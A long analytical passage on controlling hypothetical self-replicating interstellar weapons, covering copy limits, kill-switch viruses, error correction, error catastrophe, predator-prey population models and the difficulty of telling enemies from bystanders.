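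The supply switches work because the machines need certain elements that are scarce on the Moon. Sodium and chlorine, shipped from Earth as ordinary salt, are used to make magnets, glass and silicone plastics, and in the bath that reduces metal ores. Without salt, a machine cannot make motors, and so cannot make robots. The depot near the lunar south pole would hold metals mined from the remains of asteroids. Without these metals, a machine cannot make tool steel, another kind of magnet, or the cathodes of its vacuum tubes. Either Earth or the lunar depot could therefore stop the copying on its own, even if the other had lost control. Ellery and Eiben add that the depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied, and that the salt switch would not work even on Mars.

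*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) reviews these measures and concludes that error correction would suit an interstellar probe but kill switches would not. Ellery's own probe would get its metals and salts from asteroids. Nobody controls a depot at a distant star, and a sender that tried to supply one from home would need a delivery for every star the weapon reached. A switch that cuts off materials is also of limited use for a weapon, because it prevents new machines but leaves the existing ones armed.

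Error correction cannot stop the machines, so the sender still has no way to switch them off. The nearest substitute for an off switch is a part that the machines cannot make and must bring with them, like the microchips in Borgue and Hein's partially self-replicating probe. Freitas and Merkle call such supplies "vitamin parts". For example, if the first machine left with chips for 1,000 copies, there could never be more than 1,001 machines, whatever went wrong with their instructions, unless they became able to make chips. The sender has to choose this limit before launch and cannot reduce it afterwards.

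### A built-in copy limit

Ellery's alternative is a counter inside each machine, an idea he takes from living cells. Human chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that carry no instructions for building anything. Each time a cell divides, its telomeres lose 50 to 200 units of DNA, and when they become too short the cell stops dividing. Most human cells reach this point, called the Hayflick limit, after about 50 divisions.

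In Ellery's machine the instructions sit in magnetic core memory, an array of small magnetised rings that each store a single one or zero. The Apollo guidance computer used this kind of memory, which resists radiation better than microchips do. A tail of blank rings leads into the array, with one ring for each round of copying that the sender allows. Each round has four steps:

1. The parent physically removes one ring from its own tail.
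2. A second counter sets how many offspring the parent will build in this round, normally two.
3. The parent builds the blank memory for an offspring, with a tail as short as its own has become.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the new memory.

The parent must shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing cell, it survives the copying. Otherwise it could produce offspring with long tails forever. Ellery has the machine remove a physical ring because he considers this more robust than reducing a number in software. When no rings remain, neither the parent nor its offspring can make another copy.

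The counter also fixes the size of the population. With r offspring per round and no losses, n rounds produce (1 + r)ⁿ machines, or 3ⁿ with two offspring each. Ellery uses this formula for 13 rounds and gets about 1.5 million machines (exactly 1,594,323), but his figure of 424 billion for 24 rounds is the sum 3 + 3² + … + 3ⁿ. Ellery and Eiben also use this sum for 13 rounds and get about 2 million. The sum counts a surviving machine again in every round, so 3ⁿ better measures how many machines exist at the end.

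| Copying rule | Formula | After 13 rounds | After 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies in every round | 3ⁿ | 1.6 million | 282 billion |
| The same, as a running sum | 3 + 3² + … + 3ⁿ | 2.4 million | 424 billion |
| Two copies once, then no more | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 16,383 | 34 million |
| One copy in every round | 2ⁿ | 8,192 | 17 million |

Freitas and Merkle discuss the rule in the third row, under which each machine has a single "brood" and then moves on to other work. After 24 rounds, the population is more than 8,000 times smaller than in the first row, even though each machine still builds two copies. A sender can therefore control numbers by limiting how long each parent keeps copying, as well as by shortening the tail.

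The limit is less useful for a weapon that must travel far. If each flight covers ten light years, a tail of 24 rings would keep the weapon within 240 light years of home, and crossing the Galaxy would take 10,000 rings. With that many rings, the counter would no longer limit the machines' numbers in practice. The limit would be 3 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which has more than 4,700 digits, and the machines would run out of asteroids long before reaching it.

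Ellery doubts that runaway copying is a realistic danger. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he said that self-replicating machines could spread only as far as there were resources. That limit is reassuring on the Moon, where salt is scarce, but much less so for a probe that can get its materials from asteroids at almost any star.

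### When the counter fails

The second step is the weak point of this design. A machine that builds one offspring per round can remove a ring, copy itself and finish, but one that builds two with equal tails has to repeat part of the process and needs another counter to tell it when to stop. If this counter sticks, the parent keeps building offspring without removing any more rings.

Ellery compares this failure to cancer. Telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, is switched off in most human body cells but switched on in 85 to 90% of human tumours, so their cells can keep dividing past the normal limit. A stuck counter in a machine could do comparable damage. Suppose a parent with ten rings left builds 100 extra offspring. Each of them can still go through ten rounds and become 59,049 machines, so one stuck counter adds almost 6 million machines, even though the tails of all the offspring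 work perfectly.

A sender could avoid the second counter by limiting each machine to one offspring per round. Reaching 1.5 million machines would then take 20 or 21 rounds instead of 13. Reaching about 280 billion would take 38 instead of 24, which adds 1,400 years if a round takes a century. That seems a small delay to accept for removing the failure that worries Ellery most, at least for a sender with no urgent enemy.

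Ellery's own remedy is a computer virus that lies dormant in every machine. If a machine starts on a third offspring in the same round, the virus activates and disables the neural networks that control the machine. Ellery first considers setting all the connections in these networks to zero, which would make the machine print circuits with broken links. But thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on electronic parts and might bridge the gaps. He prefers to have the virus change the connections so that each network only outputs a description of itself. The machine would still have power and working circuits, but the circuits would no longer control anything useful.

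The virus would be more dependable if it had a separate way of counting offspring. If it relies on the counter that has stuck, it may never activate, because that counter still shows the machine building its second offspring. Ellery calls for several layers of protection, but they add little if a single fault can disable them all.

A fault could also damage the virus itself. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider a similar "kill" code that shuts down any new probe whose instructions have changed too much. They note that a mutation might weaken the code so that it only makes the probe more likely to fail, instead of shutting it down at once. This might not be enough to stop the machines from spreading. If each surviving machine builds two copies per round, the population keeps growing if fewer than two thirds of the machines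 fail in each round.

A safer design would make copying depend on a working part, so that a machine would become sterile if that part broke. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar experiment with tobacco, in which researchers gave the plants one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The plants can reproduce among themselves, but if they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot grow. However, Freitas and Merkle report that earlier attempts to stop modified crops from spreading their genes had only limited success.

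In 2025 Ellery still named copy limits and error correction as the safeguards for interstellar probes. He also rejected a theoretical argument that self-replication can never halt, pointing out that species go extinct. Extinction shows that a replicating population can end, but species generally die out because their surroundings change or something outcompetes them. Neither cause gives a weapon's makers a way to stop it when they choose.

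### Small failure rates and very large numbers

Suppose each machine has a small chance p of ending up with a copy limit that does not work. The expected number of failures among N machines is p × N, and the table gives it for three populations. The failure rates are illustrative, since nobody has built a copy limit to test.

| Chance of failure per machine | 1.6 million machines | 17 million machines | 282 billion machines |
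|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.6 | 17 | 282,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0016 | 0.017 | 282 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000016 | 0.000017 | 0.28 |

A safeguard that fails in one machine per billion would be excellent by most engineering standards, and would probably never fail in a force of 1.6 million machines. In a force large enough for every star in the Galaxy, it would fail 282 times. Even at one failure per trillion machines, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one machine in that larger force escapes the limit. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 28 trillion. One failure could be enough to defeat the safeguard, because a machine without a limit can eventually produce as many descendants as all the others combined.

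Ellery and Eiben scale their target for copying errors in the same way. They consider one error per billion bits routinely achievable in spacecraft, but want a rate a million times lower because they expect up to a million machines.

Wiley thinks such fears are exaggerated. The machines would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times to fill the Galaxy. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, yet many people never develop cancer. Wiley concludes that the risk of a cancer-like failure across the whole Galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of the risk in one person, and lower still with good engineering.

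Nicholson and Forgan object that a probe is not comparable to a cell, because it would probably contain a great many cell-like parts as well as complex software. This greatly changes Wiley's result. For illustration, if a probe had a million parts that could each fail as a cell does, filling the Galaxy would involve ten times as many risky events as a human lifetime. According to Ellery, cancer causes around 30% of deaths in developed countries, so a weapon that prevented such failures only as well as the human body does would be risky.

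The comparison also leaves out the help that cells get from their surroundings. The immune system can find and kill an abnormal cell because both are in the same body. Once a faulty machine has left for another star, the machines that might have detected the fault can no longer reach it. The best time to catch the fault is before launch, while the machine's parent is still beside it. Wiley expects an advanced probe to be at least as intelligent as a human, and so to recognise a badly abnormal offspring. But Ellery and Eiben want to rule out such flexible intelligence by fixing the machine's neural connections, because they consider a machine that can learn harder to control.

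Independent safeguards would improve the odds considerably. If a copy limit and a backup each fail in one machine in a million, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together in only one in a trillion. This calculation covers random faults such as radiation damage or a broken part, but not design mistakes, which every machine inherits. If the virus has a faulty trigger, the trigger is faulty in all 282 billion machines, and multiplying small probabilities makes them seem safer than they are.

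### Keeping the machines near home

Restricting where the machines can go is the simplest way to reduce both the delay and the number of possible failures. In his 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Benford argued that a society wise enough to plan 1,000-year projects would not let its machines "gobble up the galaxy". It would keep them within, he guessed, a few hundred parsecs of home (roughly 1,000 light years). Besides the danger from altered machines, he gave two economic reasons. The society might want the raw materials itself one day, and using them all up would condemn later civilisations to a low level of development. He imagined thousands of such "spheres of self-interest" in the Galaxy, with little overlap.

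Kowald, in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expects designers to give their probes only as much copying ability as they need, because greater accuracy makes each round of copying slower. Each civilisation would then have a small sphere of probes around it, even if it had never worried about losing control.

Benford did not explain how the sender would enforce the boundary. Orders from home would be of little use near the edge, because a report of a fault and the reply to it would take 2,000 years in total. A copy limit could enforce the boundary if each machine carried only enough fuel for a flight of a certain length and could not refuel without using up a ring. With ten-light-year flights, a tail of 100 rings would keep the machines within 1,000 light years but would place no useful limit on their number. Longer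 flights could allow the tail to limit both distance and number. Fifteen flights of 66 light years also cover about 1,000 light years, and fifteen rounds of copying produce 14 million machines, not far short of the 17 million stars in a sphere of that size. At a tenth of the speed of light, the fifteen flights would take about 10,000 years. Both flight lengths are illustrative.

The restriction removes much of the reason for using self-replication. Valdes and Freitas, in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980), found that self-replicating probes become better than non-replicating ones for searches of more than 1,000 stars, out to more than 100 light years. But they concluded that any non-replicating alien probe found in our solar system had most likely come from within about 1,000 light years, and any self-replicating one from much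 farther away. Benford's boundary therefore falls roughly where they expected self-replicating probes to replace non-replicating ones. Inside it, a sender that built its weapons at home would spend more but could inspect every one before launch.

How much a sender loses by accepting the boundary depends on why it built the weapon. A sender guarding its territory or attacking a known neighbour may not need a larger one. A search for unknown rivals would be severely limited, because a circle 1,000 light years in radius covers only 1/2,500 of a galactic disc 100,000 light years across. If a million civilisations were spread evenly over the disc, again an illustrative number, the weapon could reach about 400 of them. Some of the 999,600 out of range might see what it had done.

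## Would the copies keep the purpose they were given?

A copy limit works in a machine only if the instructions for obeying it have stayed intact through every round of copying. The same is true of the description of the enemy and any order to spare the makers' own planets. The machine stores all of this as bits (ones and zeros). A cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, can flip a bit during flight, and the copier can misread or miswrite one. Whether such errors would build up as Benford feared depends on how often they occur and how many the machine can repair.

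### How often a copy would be wrong

Ellery and Eiben take a formula from genetics for the fidelity F, the share of copies that carry no new error:

F = e^(−RL)

Here R is the error rate per bit, L is the length of the instructions in bits, and e is about 2.718. RL is the average number of new errors in each copy. Ellery and Eiben would like to reach a rate of one error in 10¹⁵ bits. At that rate, a machine with 10¹² bits of instructions (125 gigabytes, an illustrative length) has an RL of 0.001 and an F of 0.999, so about 0.1% of copies carry a new error.

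That sounds safe until the copies number 424 billion, Ellery's figure for a force that fills the Galaxy:

| Error rate per bit | Copies with a new error | Number among 424 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | practically all | 424 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 63% | 268 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 424 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 424,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 1 in a billion | 424 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in a trillion | 0.4 |

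The sender can expect fewer than one error in the whole force only if R × 10¹² × 424 billion is less than 1, so R must be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. The rate in the top row, which Ellery and Eiben consider routine for spacecraft, would introduce about 1,000 errors into every copy.

Errors also add up along each line of descent. At 10⁻¹⁵, some 2.4% of machines would carry at least one error after 24 generations. After the 10,000 generations that it takes to cross the Galaxy in ten-light-year hops, the average machine would carry ten, and only about one in 22,000 would still have the original instructions. (This assumes that the errors do not stop a machine from copying and that nothing repairs them.)

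Shorter instructions would help proportionally, and Ellery's design may require them. The magnetic core memory he favours for its resistance to radiation held about a million bits per cubic metre in the 1960s. At that density, 10¹² bits would fill a cube 100 metres on each side. Core rope, a read-only version with the data woven into the wiring, is only two and a half times as dense. Ellery thinks modern manufacturing might increase the density but calls this conjectural. A sender may therefore have to choose between a memory that resists radiation and one that fits in a spacecraft.

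### Repairing the instructions

The simplest protection is to store several copies of the instructions and take the majority value of each bit. With three copies, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If each copy of the bit has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of a wrong result is about 3p². More copies lower it further. The table uses a p of one in a million, which Ellery and Eiben give as typical for spacecraft communications, and the same 10¹² bits as before.

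| Copies stored | Chance that a bit comes out wrong | Errors per machine | Errors in 424 billion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | 1.3 trillion |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00001 | 4.2 million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00005 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of roughly 300,000, and nine copies easily meet the target of 2 × 10⁻²⁴. Ellery and Eiben suggest five, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* also uses redundancy, surviving extreme radiation by keeping four to ten copies of its genome.

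Error-correcting codes do the same job with less memory. One of the simplest, the Hamming code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Check A covers data bits 1, 2 and 4, check B covers 1, 3 and 4, and check C covers 2, 3 and 4. The machine sets each check bit so that the number of ones in its group, check bit included, is even. If a single bit later flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it:

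| Checks that fail | Bit to flip back |
|---|---|
| A and B | data bit 1 |
| A and C | data bit 2 |
| B and C | data bit 3 |
| A, B and C | data bit 4 |
| only one | that check bit itself |

The code fails when two bits in the same block of seven flip, because they produce the same pattern as a different single error. With the same one-in-a-million error rate, this happens in about five blocks per machine. The code therefore does almost as well as storing three copies, but needs only 75% more memory instead of 200%.

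Engineers can also nest codes, so that an outer code catches errors that the inner one misses. Spacecraft already do this when they send data home. The outer code in the standard scheme, a Reed-Solomon code, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 damaged symbols anywhere in the block. Each symbol holds eight bits, so the code works well against a particle strike that damages several neighbouring bits. Ellery and Eiben argue that designers can repeat the nesting until they reach any error rate they want, because the errors fall exponentially while the memory and processing needed rise only linearly.

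This is a strong argument, and everyday computing supports it. Wiley points out that ordinary computer memory leaks charge and has to rewrite every bit thousands of times a second, yet uncorrected errors are very rare. But those computers come from supervised factories, and their owners replace them after a few years. A probe has to build its own error-correcting circuits and then rely on them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), a paper on self-copying patterns, draws the same distinction and counts a replicator as robust only if it corrects its own errors without help from a protected environment.

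Repair also has to be frequent. Suppose a machine stores three copies of its data, and each bit has a one in 100 million chance of flipping per year (an illustrative rate). If the machine compares the copies only once, at the end of a 100-year flight, about three bits per trillion will still be wrong afterward. If it compares them every year, errors have less time to coincide, and the figure drops to 0.03. On the 40,000-year flight of Tipler's cheap probe, a machine whose repair system failed at launch would arrive with nearly half a million wrong bits per trillion. Marinko warns that repair systems also age, because radiation damages materials, atoms slowly diffuse through soldered joints, and metal whiskers grow across circuits. One of his readers suggested packing the probes in ice to shield them from radiation.

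Extra copies also do nothing about a fault in the circuit that compares them.

### What the remaining errors would do

Most errors would be harmless or disabling. An error is harmless if it falls in memory the machine does not use, or changes an instruction to another with the same effect. A disabling error might corrupt the instructions for making steel, so that the machine never builds a copy to inherit the error. Ellery and Eiben note that most mutations in living things impair function, and suggest designing the instructions to be so brittle that every mutation prevents copying.

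A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole set of instructions, would have much the same effect. Almost any change to the instructions changes the checksum. Wiley, developing a suggestion of Tipler's, proposes that an offspring with the wrong checksum should never start up. A random error has about one chance in 4.3 billion of leaving a 32-bit checksum unchanged. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would be expected to produce 424 million faulty copies, and the chance that even one of them would pass is only about 10%. The checksum must come from the original design. If each parent calculated a new one from its own instructions, the offspring of an altered parent could carry the same alteration and still pass.

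The dangerous errors are the rare ones that change what a machine does but leave it able to copy itself. Nobody knows what share of errors are of this kind, but if it were one in a million, about 424 of the 424 million faulty copies would be dangerous, and each could pass the fault on.

Natural selection would not remove them. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) explains the error threshold, biologists' term for the longest set of instructions that a replicator can maintain at a given error rate. In the simplest version, unaltered machines leave s times as many offspring as altered ones, and they persist as long as s × F is greater than 1, where F is the fraction of copies made without error. If an error in the steel recipe halves the number of offspring, s is 2 and F only has to exceed 0.5. With an F of 0.999, the recipe is safe for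 any number of generations.

An error in the description of the enemy is different, because a machine that attacks the wrong targets may copy itself just as well as its parent. In that case s is 1, s × F is always below 1, and the share of machines with the original description keeps shrinking. If the description takes up 1% of the instructions, about 10% of machines would have an altered version after 10,000 generations at the same error rate. Selection preserves the ability to copy but doesn't remove these errors, so only error correction can keep the purpose intact.

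Damage to the error correction itself would be especially serious. Ellery reports that human cells with broken genes for repairing mismatched DNA mutate 100 to 1,000 times as fast as normal cells. A thousandfold increase in the machines' error rate would raise the share of copies with a new error from 0.1% to 63%. A machine that lost its error correction entirely would probably do less harm, because its copies would have about a million errors each and almost certainly wouldn't work.

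According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), von Neumann required that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations as well as copy itself. Ellery and Eiben want copies without mutations, because a population that never varies cannot evolve. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI programs that replicate by copying their own files, which do not evolve because the copies are perfect. But Ellery and Eiben accept that error correction may only slow evolution, and that errors will eventually appear if the population outgrows its copy limit.

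They also consider letting the machines learn and evolve while steering the process, for example by having each machine score new designs against goals that the makers set. They doubt that this would give full control, and they write that partial control "is more dangerous than no control because it offers an illusion of ...". The warning is about machines that are allowed to change, but it also applies to a sender who relies on a very low error rate. If a weapon behaved perfectly at the nearest thousand stars, its makers would feel confident letting it continue, even though most of the copying and most of the errors would still be to come.

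### Errors in the machinery

Even with perfect instructions, the machines could get worse at copying themselves. Kowald, a researcher on ageing, argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that a probe's tools would have small inaccuracies in cutting, welding and weighing. The next probe's tools, made with these, would be slightly less accurate, and the errors would build up until the machines could no longer make a working copy. He stresses that this could happen "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

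Biologists call such a collapse an error catastrophe. In the 1960s they worried that it might happen in living cells, because ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, are themselves partly made of protein, so a faulty ribosome builds faultier ribosomes. Later calculations showed that if accuracy is below a certain threshold, quality declines until protein production collapses. Living cells normally stay above that threshold, where the error rate settles at a steady level.

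A calculation with illustrative percentages shows why the threshold matters. If each generation adds new defects amounting to 1% and inherits half of its parent's defects, the total never exceeds 2%. If the inherited defects instead grow by a tenth with each generation, the total reaches 57% after 20 generations and keeps rising.

Kowald's own model covers only machines below the threshold. The quality of a machine after n generations is S = qⁿ, where q is the share of quality that each generation keeps. Copying takes time T = k / (S − 0.1), where k scales the copying time, so it slows as quality falls and stops when quality reaches 10%. He sets q at 0.95, the first copying time at 500 years, the travel speed at 1% of the speed of light, and the distance between stars at five light years. With these values, the machines cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000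 years for the next 100. Copying ends after 45 generations, so they never get beyond 225 light years.

All of these values are illustrative, and the range depends heavily on q. Kowald's formula gives the following for better machines:

| Quality lost per generation | Generations before copying stops | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 light years |
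| 0.1% | about 2,300 | 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | 115,000 light years |

With a loss of one part in 10,000, the machines could cross the whole Galaxy before they broke down.

Ellery replied to Kowald in 2025 that layered error-correcting codes would eliminate the catastrophe. This doesn't answer Kowald, because codes protect stored bits and the decline he describes happens without any change to them. Ellery's second argument, which relies on precision measurement and calibration, does address the decline. A machine that copies its parent's ruler also copies the ruler's faults, but it can instead set its ruler by the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Each generation can then correct its tools against a standard that does not wear out.

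Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, but expects them to prefer faster copying to greater accuracy. This is plausible for exploration probes, whose makers would want results within their own lifetimes. It is less convincing for a sender hunting unknown rivals across the Galaxy, who has a reason to accept slower copying in exchange for greater range. Kowald's explanation for the absence of probes also has to hold for every civilisation, so one with different priorities would be enough to refute it.

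This kind of decline would be a poor safety device, though a sender who wanted to limit the weapon's range might welcome it. In Kowald's model, a machine of the fortieth generation can still copy itself, although it has only 13% of the original quality and needs about 15,000 years to do so. The model does not cover which functions fail first. If the targeting sensors wore down before the factory did, the last few generations would be the least accurate weapons and the farthest from anyone who could stop them.

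### Machines that consume other machines

Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested, in the same 1982 exchange of letters as Benford, that altered machines might solve the problem by destroying one another. They reasoned that a self-replicating machine must have some way of recognising its own kind, or it would take other machines apart for materials. Sooner or later that mechanism would fail in one machine, which would then "cannibalize" the others because they are richer and more accessible sources of raw material than rock. The Nadjs concluded that the absence of such machines near Earth does not prove that nobody ever built them.

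They supported this with the second law of thermodynamics, arguing that an infallible information system would need infinite energy. This is a good argument against promises of perfection, but a sender needs only a failure rate low enough for the number of machines, and the table of stored copies shows how little redundancy is needed to reduce random errors. The Nadjs were right, though, about the appeal of ready-made parts. By taking them from other probes, a predator probe could skip much of the mining and refining that Marinko considers the hardest step in self-replication.

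A weapon might also turn into a predator more easily than an explorer would, because it already has the habit of attacking and the means to do it, both of which an explorer would have to acquire. A failure to recognise its own kind could be enough to make a weapon attack other weapons.

Chyba and Hand (2005), in a review of astrobiology, extended the idea from single cannibals to whole food chains. They credit the biologist Stephen Palumbi with the point that models of galactic colonisation ignore ecology. If self-replicating machines can evolve, some should evolve to prey on others, which would slow the population's growth and spread through the Galaxy. Chyba and Hand warned against assuming that evolving machines would keep the behaviour their makers wanted. They also doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers for a predator-prey model, and this caution applies to all the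 later models.

Wiley objected that predators cannot catch the machines at the expanding edge unless they are faster than those machines. Prey animals on Earth are easier to catch because they do not keep moving away from a common starting point.

As an illustration, suppose the edge advances at a twentieth of the speed of light and a predator appears 1,000 light years east of the home star, when the western edge is 2,000 light years away from it. The western edge retreats as fast as the predator's descendants approach, so they can start closing the gap only when the western machines reach the edge of the Galaxy. Closing it would then take another 40,000 years, and by that time the machines would have visited every star on their side.

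Wiley concedes that predators could keep the original machines out of the region beyond the place where the predators arose, which he calls a predator shadow. He also concedes that if predators arose at enough points around the home star, they could enclose the original machines completely. He thinks so many separate mutations are unlikely, and adds that machines from other civilisations could still fill the gaps. Enclosure would be little comfort to anyone worried about a runaway weapon, since the predators surrounding the original machines would themselves be spreading outward.

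### Forgan's model

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how the numbers of predators and prey affect each other. With x for the number of ordinary probes at a star and y for the number of predators, both in thousands, the equations are:

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K) − b·x·y − outflow + inflow

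dy/dt = c·x·y − d·y − outflow + inflow

The left side of each equation is the change in number per million years. Ordinary probes copy themselves at rate a, but more slowly as their number approaches K, the most the star can support. Predators consume them at a rate that depends on b and on how often the two meet. Predators multiply by consuming probes, at a rate set by c, and die off at rate d. The outflow from one star to another is the number of probes times a flow rate times their speed, divided by the distance between the stars.

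Forgan placed 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy, in the region he considered suitable for life. He kept their positions fixed and connected them all by the shortest possible network. One star started with 1,800 ordinary probes and 1,000 predators, and the rest started empty. In the basic version, a was 0.6, b was 1.333, c and d were both 1, and K was 20, or 20,000 probes per star. The flow rate was 0.001.

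He first tried a single isolated star with no limit on probes. The two populations rose and fell in turn every 8.6 million years: predators multiplied until they ran short of probes, then died off, and the probes recovered. (A formula that Ellery gives for such cycles puts the period at about 8.1 million years.) Adding the limit of 20,000 made the swings fade until both numbers were steady. The full network gave these results:

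| Version of the model | Total population |
|---|---|
| All stars alike, flow rate 0.001 | Swings of 9.17 million years that soon fade to a steady level |
| All stars alike, flow rate a million times lower | 200 to 400 million years of adjustment, then a similar steady level |
| Copying rate varies from 0.5 to 2.0 | Lasting swings, mostly of about 8.77 million years |
| Limit varies from 5,000 to 30,000 probes | Lasting but smaller swings with no clear period |
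| Flow rate varies from 0.0001 to 0.001 | Predators and probes out of step at single stars, but in step across the Galaxy |

Ordinary probes survived in large numbers in every version, hence the conclusion, which Kipping cites, that predators do little to explain an empty Galaxy.

Setting both equations to zero for a single star, and ignoring the small flows between stars, gives a steady level of d/c, or 1,000, ordinary probes and about 430 predators. The predators have removed 95% of the probes that the star could support. Although this reduction is large, it still leaves more than 1,400 machines at every star. If the ordinary probes were weapons, a civilisation living there would gain very little from the reduction.

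The steady number of probes does not depend on how fast they copy, because a faster-growing population feeds more predators. Predators that converted prey into offspring ten times as efficiently would leave 100 probes per star instead of 1,000. Even they could not eliminate the probes in this model, because they would die off first as prey became scarce.

The results have other limits. Forgan started the probes and predators together at one star, so the model does not test the chase Wiley describes. Its stars never run out of raw material and do not move. The equations allow fractions of a probe, so a population can fall below one machine and then recover, whereas a real population would be extinct. As Chyba and Hand warned, nobody knows the right parameters. The finding that the probes survive is more believable than the nine-million-year period, which follows directly from the copying and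 death rates Forgan chose.

### Predators that can also mine

Forgan's predators starve without other probes to consume. Chen, Ni and Ong, in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unrealistic. A fox cannot live on grass, but a predator probe descends from machines that build copies out of asteroids, and a mutation that made it attack other probes would be unlikely to destroy that ability as well. They therefore added two terms to the equations:

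dx/dt = a·x − b·x·y − m·x

dy/dt = c·x·y − d·y + g·y + m·x

The new term g·y represents the growth of predators that use ordinary raw material, and m·x represents ordinary probes steadily mutating into predators. The model covers a single population, with no travel between stars and no limit on raw material. In the main example, a is 1, b is 0.5, c is 0.1, d is 0.2, g is 0.95 and m is 0.01, in arbitrary units, and ordinary probes and predators each start at 300.

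The cycles disappear. Ordinary probes decline whenever there are more than about two predators, because predators then destroy them faster than they can copy. The ordinary probes soon die out, and the predators continue to multiply by mining. With these values, the predators eventually double every 0.92 units of time, compared with 0.69 for ordinary probes that never mutated. The conversion term makes little difference, since a single mutation at the start leads to the same result. The result depends on predators mining fast enough to outpace their own losses, so that g is greater than d.

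Chen, Ni and Ong advise designers to keep a probe's ability to gather materials separate from its ability to recognise its own kind. If the two were linked as a safeguard, a single mutation could affect both. The result might be a predator that could feed only on ordinary probes, which would bring back Forgan's cycles and stop the population from growing exponentially. They give this advice because they assume that the makers want their probes to multiply. A sender afraid of a runaway weapon would want the reverse, and might even design predators that could not mine. But such predators would at best hold the population at a steady level, and only until one of them mutated and regained the ability to mine.

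Distance would slow the replacement. By Wiley's argument, predators would eliminate the ordinary machines only in the regions they could reach, while the outermost machines kept spreading ahead of them. Predators would not remove a runaway population, because some of the original weapons could escape them and the predators would take over the same asteroids and go on copying. Chen, Ni and Ong expect new predators to arise among the old ones and replace them in turn, so the machines could still be multiplying long after the last one with the sender's instructions had gone.

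## Could the machine tell an enemy from a bystander?

A weapon that kept its instructions intact would still have to apply them to whatever it found at each star. It could go wrong in four ways:

- It could take a natural object for technology.
- It could take a harmless civilisation for a hostile one.
- It could act on information that is out of date.
- It could attack the sender's own descendants, who had changed since it left.

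Better instruments would help a machine recognise a natural object, but they would not reveal what a civilisation intends. Even with a perfect view of its target, a machine could destroy a settlement that the sender's own people founded a thousand years after launch.

### What counts as an enemy

"Emits radio" is a rule a machine can check. No known natural source can produce a radio signal only about a hertz wide, according to Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*. The machine can measure a signal's width and compare it with a stored threshold.

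"Hostile" describes what a civilisation would do in a situation that may not have arisen yet, so the machine could not measure hostility directly. It would have to infer it from weapons, wars and past attacks, all of which are ambiguous. Humans, for example, keep thousands of nuclear warheads, but they built them for use against each other, and they have also sent a greeting into space on the Pioneer 10 probe. Hostility also depends on the other party, since a civilisation at war with one neighbour may be no danger to the sender. If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right that signals alone cannot carry meaning between civilisations, the machine could not find out by asking.

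The sender would have to replace "hostile" with something observable, and every substitute includes some harmless parties and leaves out some dangerous ones.

| Rule | Harmless parties it includes | Enemies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emits narrow radio signals | Every peaceful civilisation that broadcasts | Any that keep silent |
| Uses any technology | All peaceful civilisations, and the sender | Very few |
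| Can reach other stars | Explorers, settlers and the sender | Those still developing starflight |
| Has attacked another civilisation | Those that fought in self-defence | Those that have not attacked yet |
| Belongs to a known enemy species | Its peaceful descendants and exiles | Every unknown rival |

The radio rule works especially badly if the dark forest argument is right, because the most dangerous civilisations would then be the most careful to stay quiet. A frightened sender might prefer to target any technology, which would miss almost nobody and require no judgement about intentions. But that rule would also cover the sender's own planet, which has transmitters, factories and the weapon's launch site. The rule about past attacks would cover the sender too, as soon as its weapon had struck someone.

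A broad rule therefore needs an exception that describes the sender, and that description can fail too. A list of protected stars would cover only those where the sender's people lived or planned to live at launch. The machine would also have to track those stars, since a star drifting at 20 km/s relative to its neighbours moves about 67 light years in a million years. A secret code would protect new settlements too, but only while each one kept the code and a working transmitter. An enemy might also steal the code.

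### When enemies are rare

Even with a very accurate test, the machines could attack as many bystanders as enemies. Suppose they find 10,000 civilisations, of which 100 are hostile, and their test catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 99 hostile civilisations and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so half of all attacks would hit bystanders.

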